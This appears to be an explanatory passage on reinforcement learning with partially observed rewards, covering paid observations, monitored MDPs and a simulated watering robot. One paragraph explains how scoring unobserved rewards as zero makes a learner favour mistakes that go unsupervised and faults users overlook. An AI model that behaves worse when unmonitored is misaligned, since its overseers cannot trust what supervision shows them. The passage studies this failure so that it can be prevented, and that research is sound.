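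It is hard to decide when to stop paying for observations. Paying always looks worse than taking the same action without paying, so methods that choose whatever currently looks best, even under optimistic assumptions, never pay. Estimating the value of one more observation doesn't solve this, because a single observation rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many observations it would take to change which option looks best, and have the learner pay if their total cost is small compared with the expected loss from committing now. In their tests this method never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different fees.

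The fee also makes learning slower in the worst case. Over n rounds, the loss compared with always choosing the best option grows like n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For a million rounds, that is a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, again ignoring constant factors. When two options are nearly equal, trying the worse one loses almost no reward, but the full fee still applies each time the learner observes a reward.

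Krueger and colleagues also point out that a learner cannot avoid some situations, like the opening position in chess. Asking for the reward in those situations is pointless, because the learner will pass through them whatever it does. Similarly, a judgement is worth requesting only if some possible answer would change what the learner does.

### Why "unobserved" does not mean "zero"

Often a learner can't get a judgement on demand, because the supervisor is away or a sensor covers only part of a building. A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, represents this with a separate "monitor" that determines when the learner sees its reward. There is a reward at every step, but sometimes the learner receives only a marker for "unobservable".

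This differs from a task with sparse rewards, where most steps really are worth zero. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one further away. The learner sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which reduces its total reward. A common way to encourage exploration is to have the learner assume that anything untried is excellent until experience shows otherwise. Here the learner takes the nearby coin, doesn't see what it was worth, and keeps assuming it is excellent, so it never presses the button or finds out that the other coin is better.

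One solution is for the learner to keep returning to whichever combination of situation and action it has tried least, including pressing the button, but to do so less and less often over time. This provably leads to the best policy, provided that the learner can observe every reward under some circumstances.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) compared three ways of handling unobserved rewards. A simulated robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for overwatering. It could give up 0.2 points at any step to see its reward.

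| Treatment of unobserved rewards | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | Always paid to be monitored |
| Discard those steps | Paid to be monitored whenever it watered a plant |
| Fill them in with a reward model | Watered plants almost optimally and stopped paying |

Counting unobserved rewards as zero made watering a plant seem worth 0.8 points with monitoring and nothing without it. The same rule makes a harmful action look better than it is, since a mistake that loses a point under supervision appears to lose nothing without it. When a thumbs-down scores below 0 and silence scores 0, training likewise favours faults that users overlook.

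A reward model prevents this error but can cause others. When the robot could see rewards only in the left half of a room, it correctly kept watering plants in the right half. The researchers then put cacti in the right half and deducted a point each time the robot watered one. The robot had never seen a cactus where rewards were visible, and it watered the cacti about as often as it watered the plants.

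To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the same data from different random starting points. The models' predictions were similar for familiar plants but differed for new ones. The robot then planned for the most pessimistic models in a random selection. As a result, it watered one unfamiliar species about 80% less and ordinary plants slightly more. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) proves a related guarantee for small tasks. Its method converges to the policy with the best worst-case result, even if some rewards are never observable.

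Caution of this kind limits the damage from a wrong guess but can't show which guess was right. If the unfamiliar species had needed water, the cautious robot would have let it dry out, and no reward would have revealed the mistake.
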